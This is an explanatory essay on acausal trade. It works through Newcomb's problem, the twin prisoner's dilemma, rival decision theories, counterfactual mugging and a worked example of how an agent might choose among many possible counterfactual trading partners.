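# Choosing a Partner in Acausal Trade When Many Counterfactual Agents Are Possible

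## What trading with a counterfactual agent means

Acausal trade is cooperation between agents with no causal link, so neither can message, observe or affect the other. Each acts on a prediction of what the other does. The idea belongs to decision theory, which studies how an agent should choose under uncertainty, and to game theory, which studies situations where the outcome depends on the choices of several agents. In an ordinary trade, each side hands over its goods partly because the other would otherwise withhold its own or refuse to deal again. Acausal traders can't respond to each other in these ways. Each gives up something to do what the other wants because it expects the other is doing the same.

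The two agents need not resemble each other or share any goals, according to the entry on acausal trade at LessWrong, the web forum where much of the discussion took place. In the entry's toy example, one agent's goal requires mostly time and the other's requires mostly space. Either agent may find itself in an environment rich in the resource it has little use for. If each then spends its surplus on the other's goal, both goals do better, averaged over the environments the agents might have been in, than if each agent had pursued only its own.

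A counterfactual agent is an agent in a scenario that differs from the actual one. The scenario may be merely possible, or it may be real somewhere else, such as in a distant region of a very large universe. Very many agents fit that description and they may want incompatible things, so anyone who hoped to trade with them would have to choose which to deal with. Making that choice requires an account of how a trade with even one of them could work, which starts from two old puzzles about choice.

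### One choice as evidence about another

The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a version with $1,000 in a transparent box and either $1,000,000 or nothing in an opaque one. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy has already put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if she expected the agent to take only that box.

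Whatever the opaque box holds, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more. Yet an agent who takes only the opaque box can expect $990,000 (99% of a million), while an agent who takes both can expect $11,000 (1% of a million, plus the thousand). The choice is evidence about whether the money is in the box, even though it doesn't put it there, because the prediction and the choice both reflect how the agent reasons. Even weak evidence can be enough to give one-boxing the higher expected payoff. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) derives the condition that a prediction of two-boxing must be more probable if the agent takes both boxes than if it takes one, by a margin greater than the small prize divided by the large one, which is one in a thousand here.

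The twin prisoner's dilemma replaces the predictor with a second chooser. An agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting therefore pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does. But the twins know that they reason in the same way, so an agent who decides to defect has excellent evidence that her twin is deciding the same, in which case each gets only $1,000.

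In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, the philosopher David Lewis (1979) argued that the two puzzles are the same. The prediction need not come before the choice, or be made at all, as long as some process the agent cannot influence would warrant it. The best such process is a replica of the agent facing the same choice. A fellow prisoner serves as a replica, though usually a poor one. Lewis calculated that the two lines of reasoning recommend different choices once the replica's average reliability exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. This threshold is .5005, barely above chance.

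The key quantity in both formulas is the dependence *d*, which is the probability that the other party does its part if one does one's own, minus the probability that it does so if one does not. For Newcomb's predictor, *d* is 0.99 minus 0.01, or 0.98. For a party who neither shares one's reasoning nor takes account of it, *d* is zero. The *d* required in these puzzles is so low only because a million is so much more than a thousand. Where each side gives up 1 to provide 10, *d* has to exceed 0.1.

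Leslie (1991) pictures a double of himself in the other half of the universe, who throws a stone whenever Leslie does. He calls his relation to the double's throw "quasi-causing" and thinks it is just as good as causation for getting things done there. He also complains that Lewis was not persuaded by his own points.

### What the decision theories recommend

Lewis would have defected, however alike the prisoners were and however sure they were of deciding alike, because he thought that what a prisoner does has no effect on whether he gets his million. This is the reasoning of causal decision theory, which values an act by what the agent can expect it to bring about, not by what it merely indicates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* calls cooperating with one's twin "auspicious but not efficacious".

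Evidential decision theorists do count the evidence. They choose the act they would most like to learn they had chosen, so they take only one box and cooperate with the twin.

Functional decision theory, proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares, gives the same two answers for a different reason. The agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. A twin computes the same function, and a good predictor models it. Two calculators similarly give the same answer to a sum without either affecting the other. The evidential and functional theories disagree when a decision is merely correlated with an outcome. Suppose a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. In the usual account, an evidential theorist abstains because smoking would be evidence of the lesion, and so of cancer. A functional theorist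 smokes because the lesion neither computes nor models anyone's decision.

An agent that follows updateless decision theory chooses the policy that looked best before it learned which scenario is actual, and sticks to it. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (August 2009) set out the idea with a case called counterfactual mugging. A coin has landed heads, and a predictor asks the agent for $100. If the coin had landed tails, the predictor would have paid the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would hand over the $100 on heads. If the predictor is perfect and the agent starts with $100, an agent that pays ends up with an average of $5,050 across the two outcomes, while one that refuses ends up with $100. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* explains that causal and evidential theorists who have seen the coin refuse, unless they consider that they might be the predictor's simulation.

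Philosophers still disagree about whether one-boxing is rational. Causal decision theorists reply to the point that one-boxers end up richer by saying that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. They can also accept that it is rational to cultivate a one-boxing disposition beforehand, while denying that one-boxing itself is rational. *On Functional Decision Theory* traces functional decision theory to the idea that a pattern of behaviour should be judged by how good it is for the agent, and argues that a rational choice can leave people poorer. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) defends two-boxing with a chain of cases that starts with the ordinary smoking lesion, moves to a lesion that affects the smoker's decision rule, then to a prediction that is the same for every player, and ends with the standard Newcomb's problem. Anyone who accepts causal decision theory in the first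 case but rejects it in the last has to identify where in the chain they abandon it.

Yudkowsky and Soares would say that the difference arises where something models the agent's decision. That is a serious answer, but it limits which partners a trader can rely on. A functional decision theorist can count on a partner only if the partner's choice depends on the same reasoning or on a model of it, so a statistical similarity between the two is not enough.

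The problem of choosing a partner therefore arises only for theories that permit acausal trade. A causal decision theorist would not trade with any counterfactual agent, because nothing she does will affect them. Evidential, functional and updateless theorists may have partners to choose among, and according to Johannes Treutlein's *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), some variants of causal decision theory also permit such trade. The difference between theories also reduces the number of suitable partners. As Stuart Armstrong observes in *Anthropic decision theory* (2011), it would be foolish to cooperate with a causal decision theorist whom one cannot interact with, since she would not return the favour.

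### Four agents in two scenarios

Owen Cotton-Barratt's LessWrong post *Counterfactual trade* (9 March 2015) describes how such a trade might work between scenarios. He called the post rough notes and said that all of it assumes acausal trade basically works.

A and B live in scenario X. A can see a counterfactual scenario, Y, which contains their counterparts A′ and B′, who are very similar to A and B respectively. To B′, X is a counterfactual scenario. Cotton-Barratt also wants each scenario to be salient from the other, meaning that it comes readily to mind. The trade is between A and B′. A gives something up to help B, and B′ gives something up to help A′.

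| | Scenario X | Scenario Y |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives | A | B′ |
| Who receives | B | A′ |
| Whose gain repays the giver | A′, in Y | B, in X |

The trade is between A and B′, not between A and B, even though A and B live in the same world and can talk. B gives nothing, and neither trader receives anything. In return for what A gives, A′ benefits in Y, and in return for what B′ gives, B benefits in X. Cotton-Barratt therefore requires A to care about A′ and B′ to care about B. If A didn't care about A′, A would be giving something up only to benefit a stranger, and if B′ didn't care about B, A would have nothing to offer that B′ wants. He suggests that people might care about a counterpart either because a large multiverse may really contain such people, or because acting as if one traded with them is a workable approximation to what one would ideally do. Whether B′ has to be real is a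 separate question.

In the simplest case, the agents' positions are reversed in the other world. Suppose A has had a good harvest and B a ruined one, and A can give B grain that is worth 1 to A and 10 to B. In Y the harvests are reversed, so B′ can give A′ grain that is worth 1 to B′ and 10 to A′. If A and B′ both give, A loses 1 and A′ gains 10, while B′ loses 1 and B gains 10, so each agent and its counterpart together gain 9. If both keep their grain, nobody gains or loses. If A gives and B′ does not, A and A′ together lose 1.

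This is the twin prisoner's dilemma again, with a pair of counterparts in place of each prisoner. Keeping the grain leaves A better off by 1 whatever B′ does, so a causal theorist with no other motive would keep it. If A counts a gain to A′ as A's own, gives the two scenarios equal weight and does not accept the causal theory, A should hand over the grain whenever *d* exceeds 0.1.

Cotton-Barratt suggests that the golden rule is essentially what people would arrive at by trading with the scenario in which their positions are reversed, though he does not claim that the rule actually arose this way. One commenter, evand, gave the everyday version: "I know they would have done the same for me." Another, Lumifer, objected that helping a friend with no hope of repayment is plain altruism, not trade. The two can look identical from the outside, but only an altruist would still give after learning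 that B′ would have kept the grain. Cotton-Barratt accepts that people who engage in such trade would put less effort into helping those who cannot or would not take part.

Some situations are harder to reverse than a blight that could have struck either field. The commenter gjm gave the example of a white slaveowner in the early nineteenth-century United States. He and a person he enslaved could not plausibly have swapped positions while both remained anything like themselves. Cotton-Barratt conceded that the scenario is underspecified, but replied that the trade doesn't require an exact reversal. A scenario in which the enslaved person has some other kind of power over the owner would be enough.

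### What A has to predict

A has to get four things right about B′, with no contact to help.

One is that B′ exists. *Acausal trade*, an introductory post, models the situation as a set of rooms. Each room's agent exists only with some probability and can act only in that room, but it may sacrifice some of its own utility to raise another agent's. An agent in this situation can only estimate how likely it is that a suitable partner exists. The LessWrong entry proposes that the agent scale its effort to that probability.

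A must also know what B′ wants, which is easier here than in most acausal trades because A can observe B. B′ is very similar to B and cares about B, so it probably wants whatever is good for B. Someone trading with an unknown civilisation would have to guess its goals without any evidence.

B′ must also model A. If B′ never considers scenario X, B′ may still feed A′ out of kindness, but that help doesn't depend on A's giving. The similarities in Cotton-Barratt's set-up do little to meet this condition, because they hold between A and A′ and between B and B′, whereas the trade needs a connection between A and B′. That connection could come from a shared way of reasoning, as with the twins, if A and B′ both ask whether to help a person whose position they might have been in and work through the question in the same way. It could also come from prediction, which can work even when each agent's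 choice depends on predicting the other's. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) describes programs called FairBots, each of which cooperates once it has proved that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots on separate computers can both find such a proof and print their answers at the same moment. Neither affects the other, but no run ends with one cooperating and the other defecting.

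Finally, B′ must reciprocate, but it might predict A's gift correctly and keep the grain anyway. The LessWrong entry answers that a sufficiently intelligent partner would foresee a plan to back out at the last moment and would not give in the first place. This works for agents who can predict each other that closely. The commenter kokotajlod wrote that two AI systems might simulate each other and check that both had bound themselves to the deal, but he did not think a human could do this. For people, then, *d* probably depends on a rough similarity in reasoning and is well below 1.

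Suppose A assigns an 80% probability to each of the four uncertain conditions, given the ones before it, and B′ gives only if it predicts that A will give. The chance of a return is then 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, and giving up grain worth 1 to A brings an expected return of about 4.1. At 50% each, the chance falls to one in sixteen and the expected return to about 0.6, so A should keep the grain.

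## Why there are many candidates and why the choice matters

In the grain story A never had to look for a partner, because the story began with B′ already in place. A trader outside a story would have to find one, and the following argument suggests that she would also have to choose:

1. To trade with a counterfactual agent, she needs a model of it, covering whether it exists, what it wants and whether it would return a favour.
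2. Many agents fit any description of the partner that she can give.
3. She cannot do what all of them want, because their wishes conflict or compete for the same limited resources.
4. No observation tells her which of them is the partner.

If all this is right, what she does depends on whom she decides to model. She needs a selection principle, a rule for deciding which candidate to trade with or how much weight to give each one. But each of the four claims needs some qualification, and in some cases the problem disappears.

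### How much a trader has to know

To do what a partner wants, a trader needs at least a rough idea of what that is. *Acausal trade* points out that people know others exist with similar goals, problems and resource limits, without knowing about any of them in particular. A trader can therefore model a kind of agent instead of an individual. She then has fewer details to get right, but she still has to decide which kind to model, and every agent belongs to many kinds.

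The LessWrong discussion *help me understand how do multiverse acausal trades work* opens with a typical story in which someone who wants as many triangles as possible does something that an agent in another universe would like, and that agent makes triangles in return. One commenter objected that there are more possible agents than atom-femtoseconds in the universe (one atom-femtosecond is the use of one atom for a millionth of a billionth of a second), so using even one to model a particular agent would give that agent more than its share.

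The count is believable. The observable universe holds about 10⁸⁰ atoms and is about 4 × 10³² femtoseconds old. If agents could differ in 400 independent yes-or-no respects, the number of possible agents would be many times the product of those two figures. But the conclusion about shares follows only if all these agents are about equally probable. If some kinds are far more common than others, a trader can reasonably devote far more resources to them. The commenter allowed that sufficiently intelligent agents might have only between ten and about 10³⁰ plausible sets of preferences, but thought this would require extraordinarily specific circumstances.

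Another commenter replied that trade only requires finding a suitable partner, and that the search is limited to agents who can consider each other and who each want something the other can make. Many agents may also be easy to satisfy. For example, agents who each want a different intricate arrangement of molecules might all accept a lot of granite spheres as good enough. The first commenter answered that "finding" a partner assumes a great deal, since a trader would have to average over all the possible agents to get any value from the trade. The proposed restrictions exclude many agents but still leave more than one candidate.

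Stories with only two traders hide how little each side could know. The storyteller tells the reader that the other agent exists and what it likes, but the traders would have only a general picture of what agents there are, including a guess at how those agents picture agents like them. The example of one agent who needs time and another who needs space avoids this difficulty by assuming that these are the only two resources and that computing power is unlimited. *Acausal trade* concedes that when goals are more complex, an agent might be unable to conclude that any specific partner has a meaningful chance of existing and trading.

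The complaint has less force against trades between neighbours. A has met B, has seen both fields and knows that the blight could have struck either, so A knows much more about B than anyone knows about a triangle-maker in another universe.

### More than one reversed scenario

A description that sounds exact can fit more than one scenario, even when the people involved know each other. Under the golden rule, it seems that gjm's slaveowner should consider the scenario in which he and a man he enslaves have swapped places. But a great many scenarios meet Cotton-Barratt's looser condition, that the enslaved man has some kind of power over the owner.

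Suppose a slave owner considers acausal trade with a counterfactual version of the man he enslaves, in a scenario where their positions are reversed. In one such scenario, pirates have captured the owner, and the other man, who was born free, can pay the ransom. In another, the owner is ill and only the other man can fetch a doctor. In both, the man with the power presumably wants his enslaved counterpart to be better off, so the two candidates agree about whom the owner should help. They differ over how much he should do. If each side returns only a favour of similar size, an owner who models the ransom has a reason to free the man he enslaves, while an owner who models the illness has a reason to look after him when he is sick and perhaps to do nothing more. Both scenarios reverse the two men's positions, so that description alone doesn't determine which one the owner should use.

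Cotton-Barratt thought that many counterfactuals are underspecified in this way. He expected people to be less confident of having a trading partner when the counterfactual is harder to construct, and to require a larger reward relative to what they give up. If the dependence *d* falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the return must be worth more than five times what they give up, instead of one and a quarter times. Unfortunately, this kind of trade therefore gives the stronger of two people less reason to help the weaker when their society makes it harder to imagine them changing places.

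### When the number of candidates does no harm

A trader with a thousand candidates who all want the same act does not need to choose among them, because she can perform the act without knowing which of them will respond. The slaveowner is partly in this position, since every candidate in the two scenarios would welcome better treatment for the man he enslaves.

Different wishes can also be compatible. If one candidate wants a bridge across a river and another wants more stone buildings, a stone bridge pleases both. If no single act would please everyone, the trader may have enough resources to serve each candidate separately, especially if they are as easy to please as the ones who would accept granite spheres.

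The choice matters when a trader cannot help every candidate. Sometimes candidates merely compete, as when two villages each want a bridge and there is only enough stone for one. The village without a bridge is no worse off than if the trader had built nothing. In other cases, helping one candidate harms another, as when a bridge would block the tall ships that another candidate wants to let through. Whether such opposed candidates cancel out, as rival gods might in Pascal's wager, is a separate question. Competing candidates do not cancel out, so a trader who gives them equal weight must still choose where to build the bridge.

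### What evidence can settle

A trader can learn something about her candidates from observation. One participant in *help me understand how do multiverse acausal trades work* thought that an advanced civilisation could survey the technological species within its reach and extrapolate to the rest. Another was less hopeful, because nobody knows how far the universe extends beyond what can be observed, or what proportion of its inhabitants would trade. In an infinite universe, defining that proportion requires some way of measuring one infinite set of agents against another.

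Such a survey could show which kinds of agent are common, and so change how much weight each deserves, but it couldn't identify the partner. In an ordinary sale the partner is whoever takes the goods and pays for them, but in an acausal trade nothing passes between the two sides. If A gives to B, A sees the same thing whether B′ gives the grain or keeps it.

For the same reason, A can never check an estimate of *d* against results. Two traders with different estimates could each conclude that the other was unsuitable and miss a profitable trade every time without discovering the mistake. So no observation can show which candidates would respond, although some observations can distinguish between kinds of agent.

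### The candidate also has to choose

B′ faces as many possibilities as A does. A might choose B′, work out what B′ wants and provide it, while B′ is modelling a different agent. Cotton-Barratt thought it generally very hard to predict how likely different worlds are and how likely their agents are to predict one's own world.

If A and B′ each see *n* equally suitable candidates and pick one at random, the chance that B′ picks A is 1/*n*. B′'s action is connected to A's gift only if B′ picks A, so *d* is at most 1/*n*. The grain trade requires a *d* above 0.1, so it fails with ten or more candidates. If the grain costs 10 and is worth 20, *d* has to exceed 0.5, and the trade fails with two or more candidates.

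Reasoning alike is not enough to solve the problem of choosing a partner. *Acausal trade* recounts a game devised by Douglas Hofstadter, who coined the word "superrationality" for the way players who reason alike can converge on cooperation without communicating. Twenty players who don't know one another's identities can each ask for a billion dollars. If exactly one player asks, that player gets the money. Otherwise, nobody gets anything. The best policy for all of them to follow is to ask with a probability of one in twenty, but then exactly one player asks only about 38% of the time. If the players had known who was the oldest, they could all have concluded that the oldest should ask, which would have guaranteed the money. They needed a difference between them that every player could see and would expect the others to use.

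Acausal trade is also harder when one agent is much more common than the other. An unusual agent can reasonably model a common kind of agent, because there are so many of them, but agents of that kind have much less reason to model the unusual one and no way to learn that it exists. The candidates the unusual agent knows best may therefore be the least likely to choose it as a partner.

Two traders who have chosen each other may still have to decide what to do. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* treats cooperation with unseen agents as a bargaining problem in which the players are uncertain about one another's values and circumstances. It separately addresses how they choose a compromise.

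### Ada's ten sacks

An invented example with made-up numbers shows how much can depend on the choice. Ada owns land and has ten sacks of grain to spare, which she can give to one cause. Giving them away costs her *c* = 10. There are three candidates, and any of them who reciprocates does something worth *b* = 20 to her, as Ada counts it:

- Ben is Ada's labourer. In a scenario with their roles reversed, Ben′ owns the land and Ada′ works for him. Ben′ wants Ben to have the sacks, and would reciprocate by giving grain to Ada′.
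- S is a common class of distant landowners who want travellers fed. They would reciprocate by doing something Ada values on their own land.
- Cora inherited nothing, because her family lost when lots were drawn for the land sixty years ago. Had the draw gone otherwise, Cora would have been the heir, and Cora′ is the heir in that scenario. She wants Cora to have the sacks, and would reciprocate by helping Ada′, who has no land there.

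Each candidate's scenario has a prior weight, *w*, which is the probability or measure that Ada gives it before taking account of her own situation. The weight is relative to the actual scenario, so if *w* is 3, Ada counts a benefit in the candidate's scenario three times as heavily as the same benefit in the actual one.

Suppose a candidate gives with probability *p* if Ada gives and *q* if she does not. Giving is then worth *wpb* − *c* to Ada, and keeping the grain is worth *wqb*. Since *d* is *p* − *q*, giving is better by *wdb* − *c*. If Ben′ would give with probability 0.9 when Ada gives and 0.1 when she does not, giving is worth 18 − 10 = 8 and keeping is worth 2, so Ada gains 6 by giving. The formula leaves out whatever Ben′ would have done for Ada′ anyway, because that doesn't depend on Ada giving.

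| Candidate | Cause | *w* | *d* | Expected return (*wdb*) | Return minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben′ | Ben | 1 | 0.8 | 16 | +6 |
| S | Travellers | 3 | 0.1 | 6 | −4 |
| Cora′ | Cora | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | −5 |

Only Ben′'s expected return makes up for what Ada gives up, so she should give the sacks to Ben. S has three times the weight of Ben′, but the distant owners mostly do what they would have done without Ada. Cora′ is a poor partner because even if *d* were 1, the expected return would be only 10, which just equals what Ada gives up.

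The result for S is much less secure. If *d* for S were 0.4 instead of 0.1, the expected return would be 24, and the travellers should get the grain. *d* only has to exceed about 0.17 for S to return more than Ada gives up, and about 0.27 for S to overtake Ben′. Ada might revise her estimate that far after deciding that landowners everywhere are likely to work through the same question she is. Whether Ben gets the grain depends on this estimate, and nothing she could observe would show whether 0.1 or 0.4 was right.

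Even if each candidate would return a proportionate share, Ada cannot divide the sacks without deciding how much each candidate counts. *Acausal trade* suggests scaling effort to the probability that each partner exists. If she therefore divides the grain in proportion to *w*, two thirds of it goes to the travellers and her total expected return is about 8.1, which is less than she gives up. If a "partner" has to be an agent whose giving depends on hers, dividing the grain in proportion to *w* × *d* fits the suggestion better. Her expected return is then about 11.7, which is more than she gives up but less than the 16 she would get by giving everything to Ben.

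The table is also accurate only if a gift to one cause is evidence only about the candidate who favours that cause. If Cora′ would be more likely to help Ada′ if she predicted that Ada gives to Ben, Ben's row should also include the return from Cora′'s help.

### What a selection principle has to do

Four tests help in judging a principle for choosing among such candidates.

A rule for choosing a partner has to yield an answer. "Trade with the person whose position is the reverse of yours" doesn't give the slaveowner one, because it leaves open whether to model the ransom or the illness. "Trade with the agent in the most similar world" gives no answer without a way to measure similarity between worlds. The answer can be a set of weights instead of a single agent, as long as Ada can use it to decide where to send the grain.

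Each side must also be able to arrive at the other. If Ada's rule is to trade with whoever would have had the land under the other result of the draw, she arrives at Cora′, and Cora′ arrives at Ada by the same rule. If Ada's rule is instead to trade with whichever candidate has the greatest weight, she arrives at S. The owners in S, applying that rule from their own position, probably arrive at one another or at some other large class, and have no reason to choose one landowner with ten sacks. Arriving at each other isn't sufficient, as the case of Cora′ shows, but without it *d* will be close to zero.

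Ada's answer should not change when she describes the same agents differently. Suppose she notices that the owners in S live in four regions and lists them as four candidates with a weight of 0.75 each. If she chooses the candidate with the greatest weight, she now chooses Ben′, whose weight is 1, although nothing in any scenario has changed. She can avoid this by comparing acts instead of agents. Each region contributes 0.75 × 0.1 × 20 = 1.5 to the case for feeding travellers, and the four together contribute 6, the same as before. Adding the contributions works because the owners in all four regions want the same thing, but it doesn't tell her what weights to start from.

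Finally, Ada has to be able to compute the answer without using so many resources that the trade is no longer worthwhile. Her gain from trading with Ben′ is 6, so finding him should not take resources worth more than that to her. A rule that requires her to examine every possible agent fails this test. One commenter in *help me understand how do multiverse acausal trades work* noted that an agent with unlimited time and no preference for earlier rewards might find it worthwhile to model everyone if that took a finite time, but didn't accept that the time would be finite. Another pointed out that if the true distribution of agents is too hard for a superintelligence to work out, many other agents presumably aren't using it to trade either. Any partner Ada could reach is probably using a shortcut too, so she has to look for a shortcut that both of them would use.

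## Whether an agent that never exists can be a partner

Ada's table has a row for every candidate, but it doesn't show whether each one exists. There are three grades of counterfactual agents, and a trader has to decide which of them can be partners.

Some counterfactual agents are real elsewhere. If the universe is large enough, a distant planet may have someone very like Ben who owns the land and someone very like Ada who works on it. Others are merely possible, meaning that their scenario could have come about but is real nowhere. Cora′ is one of these if no such planet exists for Cora, because the lots could have fallen the other way. The remaining agents belong to logically impossible scenarios. If the families had settled the matter by looking up whether the millionth digit of pi is odd, it would have felt just like drawing lots, because nobody in the room knew the answer. But the other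 family could have won only if pi had a different value, which it could not have.

A candidate's grade can determine what Ada should do. Suppose the universe is large enough to contain the distant landowners in S, but not near-duplicates of Ada and her neighbours. If only real agents count, Ben′ and Cora′ cannot be partners, which leaves only S. S returns less than Ada gives up, so she should keep the grain.

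### Trading with a figment

The commenter Lumifer made the simplest objection to Cotton-Barratt's proposal, which is that a counterfactual scenario by definition doesn't exist, so B′ is a figment of A's imagination. Lumifer was asking how anyone could trade with a figment, not why anyone would want to.

Cotton-Barratt replied with his two reasons for caring about a counterpart. On what he called the direct interpretation, the multiverse contains people like B′, and A's ability to picture them is some evidence that it does. On the instrumental interpretation, A's real partners are other people who also act as though they were trading with figments. He thought acting this way tended to produce better outcomes for everyone.

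Being able to picture B′ is, by itself, weak evidence that someone like B′ exists, since people can also picture griffins. But A has built her picture from things she knows to be possible, namely two farmers, two fields and a blight. That gives her a reason to expect such people somewhere if the universe is large, though not if it is small.

Lumifer answered that anyone who assumes the other worlds exist shouldn't call the people in them counterfactual. This is partly a dispute about a word, but in both of Cotton-Barratt's replies A is dealing with someone real. That is B′ on the direct interpretation, and everyone who follows the same rule on the instrumental one, where A imagines B′ only to work out what the rule requires. Another commenter argued similarly that the friend who would help in an imagined emergency resembles the friend who will be there in a real one, so it makes sense to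 treat him well now.

The instrumental reply also changes what A has to estimate. The dependence *d* is now about whether A's following the rule makes real people more likely to follow it too, rather than about B′, whose generosity A could imagine to be as great as she liked. Neither reply supports a trade with an agent who exists nowhere and represents nobody.

### Counterfactual mugging

Counterfactual mugging, which Wei Dai used to introduce updateless decision theory, is the standard test of whether a merely possible scenario can give anyone a reason to act. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) had presented the case on LessWrong five months earlier, on 19 March according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. Nesov's version has the same stakes, but the predictor is Omega, a perfectly honest being. Omega asks for $100 if the coin lands tails, and if it lands heads, gives $10,000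 to anyone who would have paid on tails.

Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 more in expectation than a policy of refusing, but once the coin has landed tails, paying costs $100 and gains nothing.

Nesov ruled out the easy reasons for paying. The agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed, so she can't commit herself in advance, for example by signing a contract to lose $1,000 if she refuses. She will never meet Omega again, so she has no reputation to protect. In a postscript, Nesov addressed the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which different outcomes happen in different branches of reality. He stipulated that the coin lands the same way in the overwhelming majority of branches, and that the agent doesn't care about the rest. The self who would have received $10,000 is therefore, for practical purposes, merely possible.

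The mugging is a trade with Omega as the go-between. The agent gives something up and her counterpart in the heads scenario gains, just as A gives up grain and A′ gains. In Ada's formula, *w* is 1 because the coin is fair, and *d* is 1 because Omega's prediction is perfect, so the return minus the cost is $9,900. Multiplying this by the one-half probability of tails gives Nesov's $4,950.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes an equivalent game that doesn't need a superbeing who tosses a coin. Alice draws a high or low card and may show it. If she shows her low cards, she can't keep a high card secret, because not showing it would give it away. So the Alice who draws a low card has to hide it to protect the Alice who draws a high one, even if she would do better by showing it.

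### The case for paying

The philosopher Christopher Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, set out a theory on which the agent pays. He called it cohesive decision theory. A comprehensive strategy, in his terms, assigns an act to every decision problem the agent could face. She finds the strategy with the highest value of

CoEU(CS) = Σ *ic*(*wᵢ* : CS) · *iu*(*wᵢ*)

and does what it prescribes for the problem she is in. Here *wᵢ* is a possible world (not a prior weight), *ic* is her initial credence, or degree of belief, in that world on the supposition that she follows the strategy, and *iu* is the utility she initially gives it. What she has learned still matters, because it determines which part of the strategy applies to her. But learning that the coin landed tails doesn't remove the heads world from the sum.

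*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) separates two steps an agent must take to act as she would ideally have committed herself to act: choosing a decision rule instead of a single act, and no longer conditioning on what she has observed. The paper adds that the second step, updatelessness, makes no difference in a twin version of a game where each player makes one choice without observing anything. A trader can therefore cooperate with a real twin without being updateless. She needs updatelessness only if she has seen something that rules out her partner's scenario.

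Newcomb's problem can't show whether to take that step, because cohesive, functional and evidential decision theory all recommend the same choice in it (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024, *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*).

One argument for taking Omega's deal is that causal and evidential theorists would see the value of agreeing to it beforehand but refuse when the moment comes, which LessWrong's entry calls dynamic inconsistency. A contributor to *Two Types of Updatelessness* argues that, by ordinary expected-utility reasoning, an agent who could turn herself today into someone who pays tomorrow should do so, and that a theory which has to be replaced in this way isn't worth studying.

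Defenders of the standard theories can reply that such an agent merely lacks a useful ability. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne argued this in 2004 about agents who do badly because they can't bind themselves to a plan. Meacham answers that this shows only that the agent would do well in some other situation. Cohesive decision theory gives her the benefits of binding herself without her having done so, or even having made a plan.

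A symmetrical version of the mugging strengthens the case for paying. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100, then pays $10,000 if the agent would have paid on the other result. An agent who always pays makes $9,900 for certain, while one who never pays makes nothing. This supports updatelessness less than it seems to, because an evidential theorist who has seen the coin will also pay. Her paying is evidence that she would have paid on the other result, and she receives the $10,000 in the actual world. In Nesov's version, and in A's trade with B′, the giver never receives anything.

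### The case for refusing

The agent who refuses to pay can agree that paying was the better policy. She can say it was better only for someone who didn't know how the coin had landed, and she does know.

In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni makes this point about Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. An updateless theorist says that taking one box is the policy that makes the most money, even for an agent who can see what is in both boxes. DiGiovanni replies that this is true only relative to a prior the agent no longer holds, so the argument assumes what it was supposed to prove. He accepts that it might be reasonable to convince oneself of updatelessness beforehand.

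Meacham makes the same accusation against people who asked him why an agent should do what seems reasonable by her initial credences instead of her current ones. If "reasonable" means whatever standard decision theory prescribes, he says, the question already assumes that theory. He would judge a decision theory by whether its prescriptions are intuitively correct. I expect this test to change few people's minds, because their intuitions differ on whether it is right to pay Omega.

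An agent might also take a position in between and give a merely possible scenario less weight than a real one. To justify giving $100 for $10,000, she has to give the heads scenario only 1% of the actual one's weight. If Omega had offered $101, she would have to give it about 99%. Ada gives up grain worth 10 to her for an expected return of 16 from Ben′, so if Ben′ is merely possible, she should give only if his scenario gets more than 62.5% of the weight of a real one. If she is unsure whether Ben′ is real, she can weight his scenario by her probability that he is.

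The dispute matters much less if the universe is large. According to *EDT with updating double counts*, an evidential theorist in a large and sufficiently random world acts updatelessly whether or not she excludes the worlds where she doesn't exist. The coin there lands heads for some of her near-duplicates and tails for others. When she sees tails, she learns which of them she is, but she can't rule out the ones who saw heads. Her paying is also evidence that the others would pay too. If she cares about them, this gives her an ordinary reason to pay, although Nesov's postscript removes that reason.

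### Insurance that comes too late

The victim of a counterfactual mugging existed before the coin toss, or could have. Stuart Armstrong argued in 2017 that deals to cover the possibility of never having existed are different. He was arguing against a universal pre-existence agreement, in which every agent acts as all possible agents would have agreed to act before any of them knew who would exist.

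The argument for such an agreement looks like the argument for one-boxing, but Armstrong thought it lacked the crucial part, profit. An agent may understand that her choices are correlated with predictions but still decide as a causal theorist. She can see that one-boxers end up richer, so she has a reason now to change how she decides. But if Omega then tells her that the coin has already landed tails, the same understanding gives her no reason to become someone who pays, because the change can now only lose her $100, although a sensible agent would have changed earlier.

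Armstrong then replaces the coin with arithmetic. Omega asks for $100 because 17 × 19 = 323, and would have paid $10,000 if the product had been anything else. The agent may not know the product at first, and could commit to paying before she works it out. Armstrong thinks she should clearly do the multiplication instead, and he says the same of any fact that is easy to check. An agent who first thinks about the mugging when she hears how the coin landed is likewise lucky to know the result before committing, and needn't act as if she didn't know it.

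In the arithmetic example, if the agent really gives each answer a probability of one half, committing to pay has an expected value of $4,950. Checking first has an expected value of zero, because Omega would foresee her refusal. The example is therefore less decisive than it looks, since Armstrong's verdict assumes that such brief ignorance is the wrong starting point. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* raises the question of where the one half comes from in the original case, and *Two Types of Updatelessness* concedes that it is confusing what the "real prior" is when the uncertainty is about logic.

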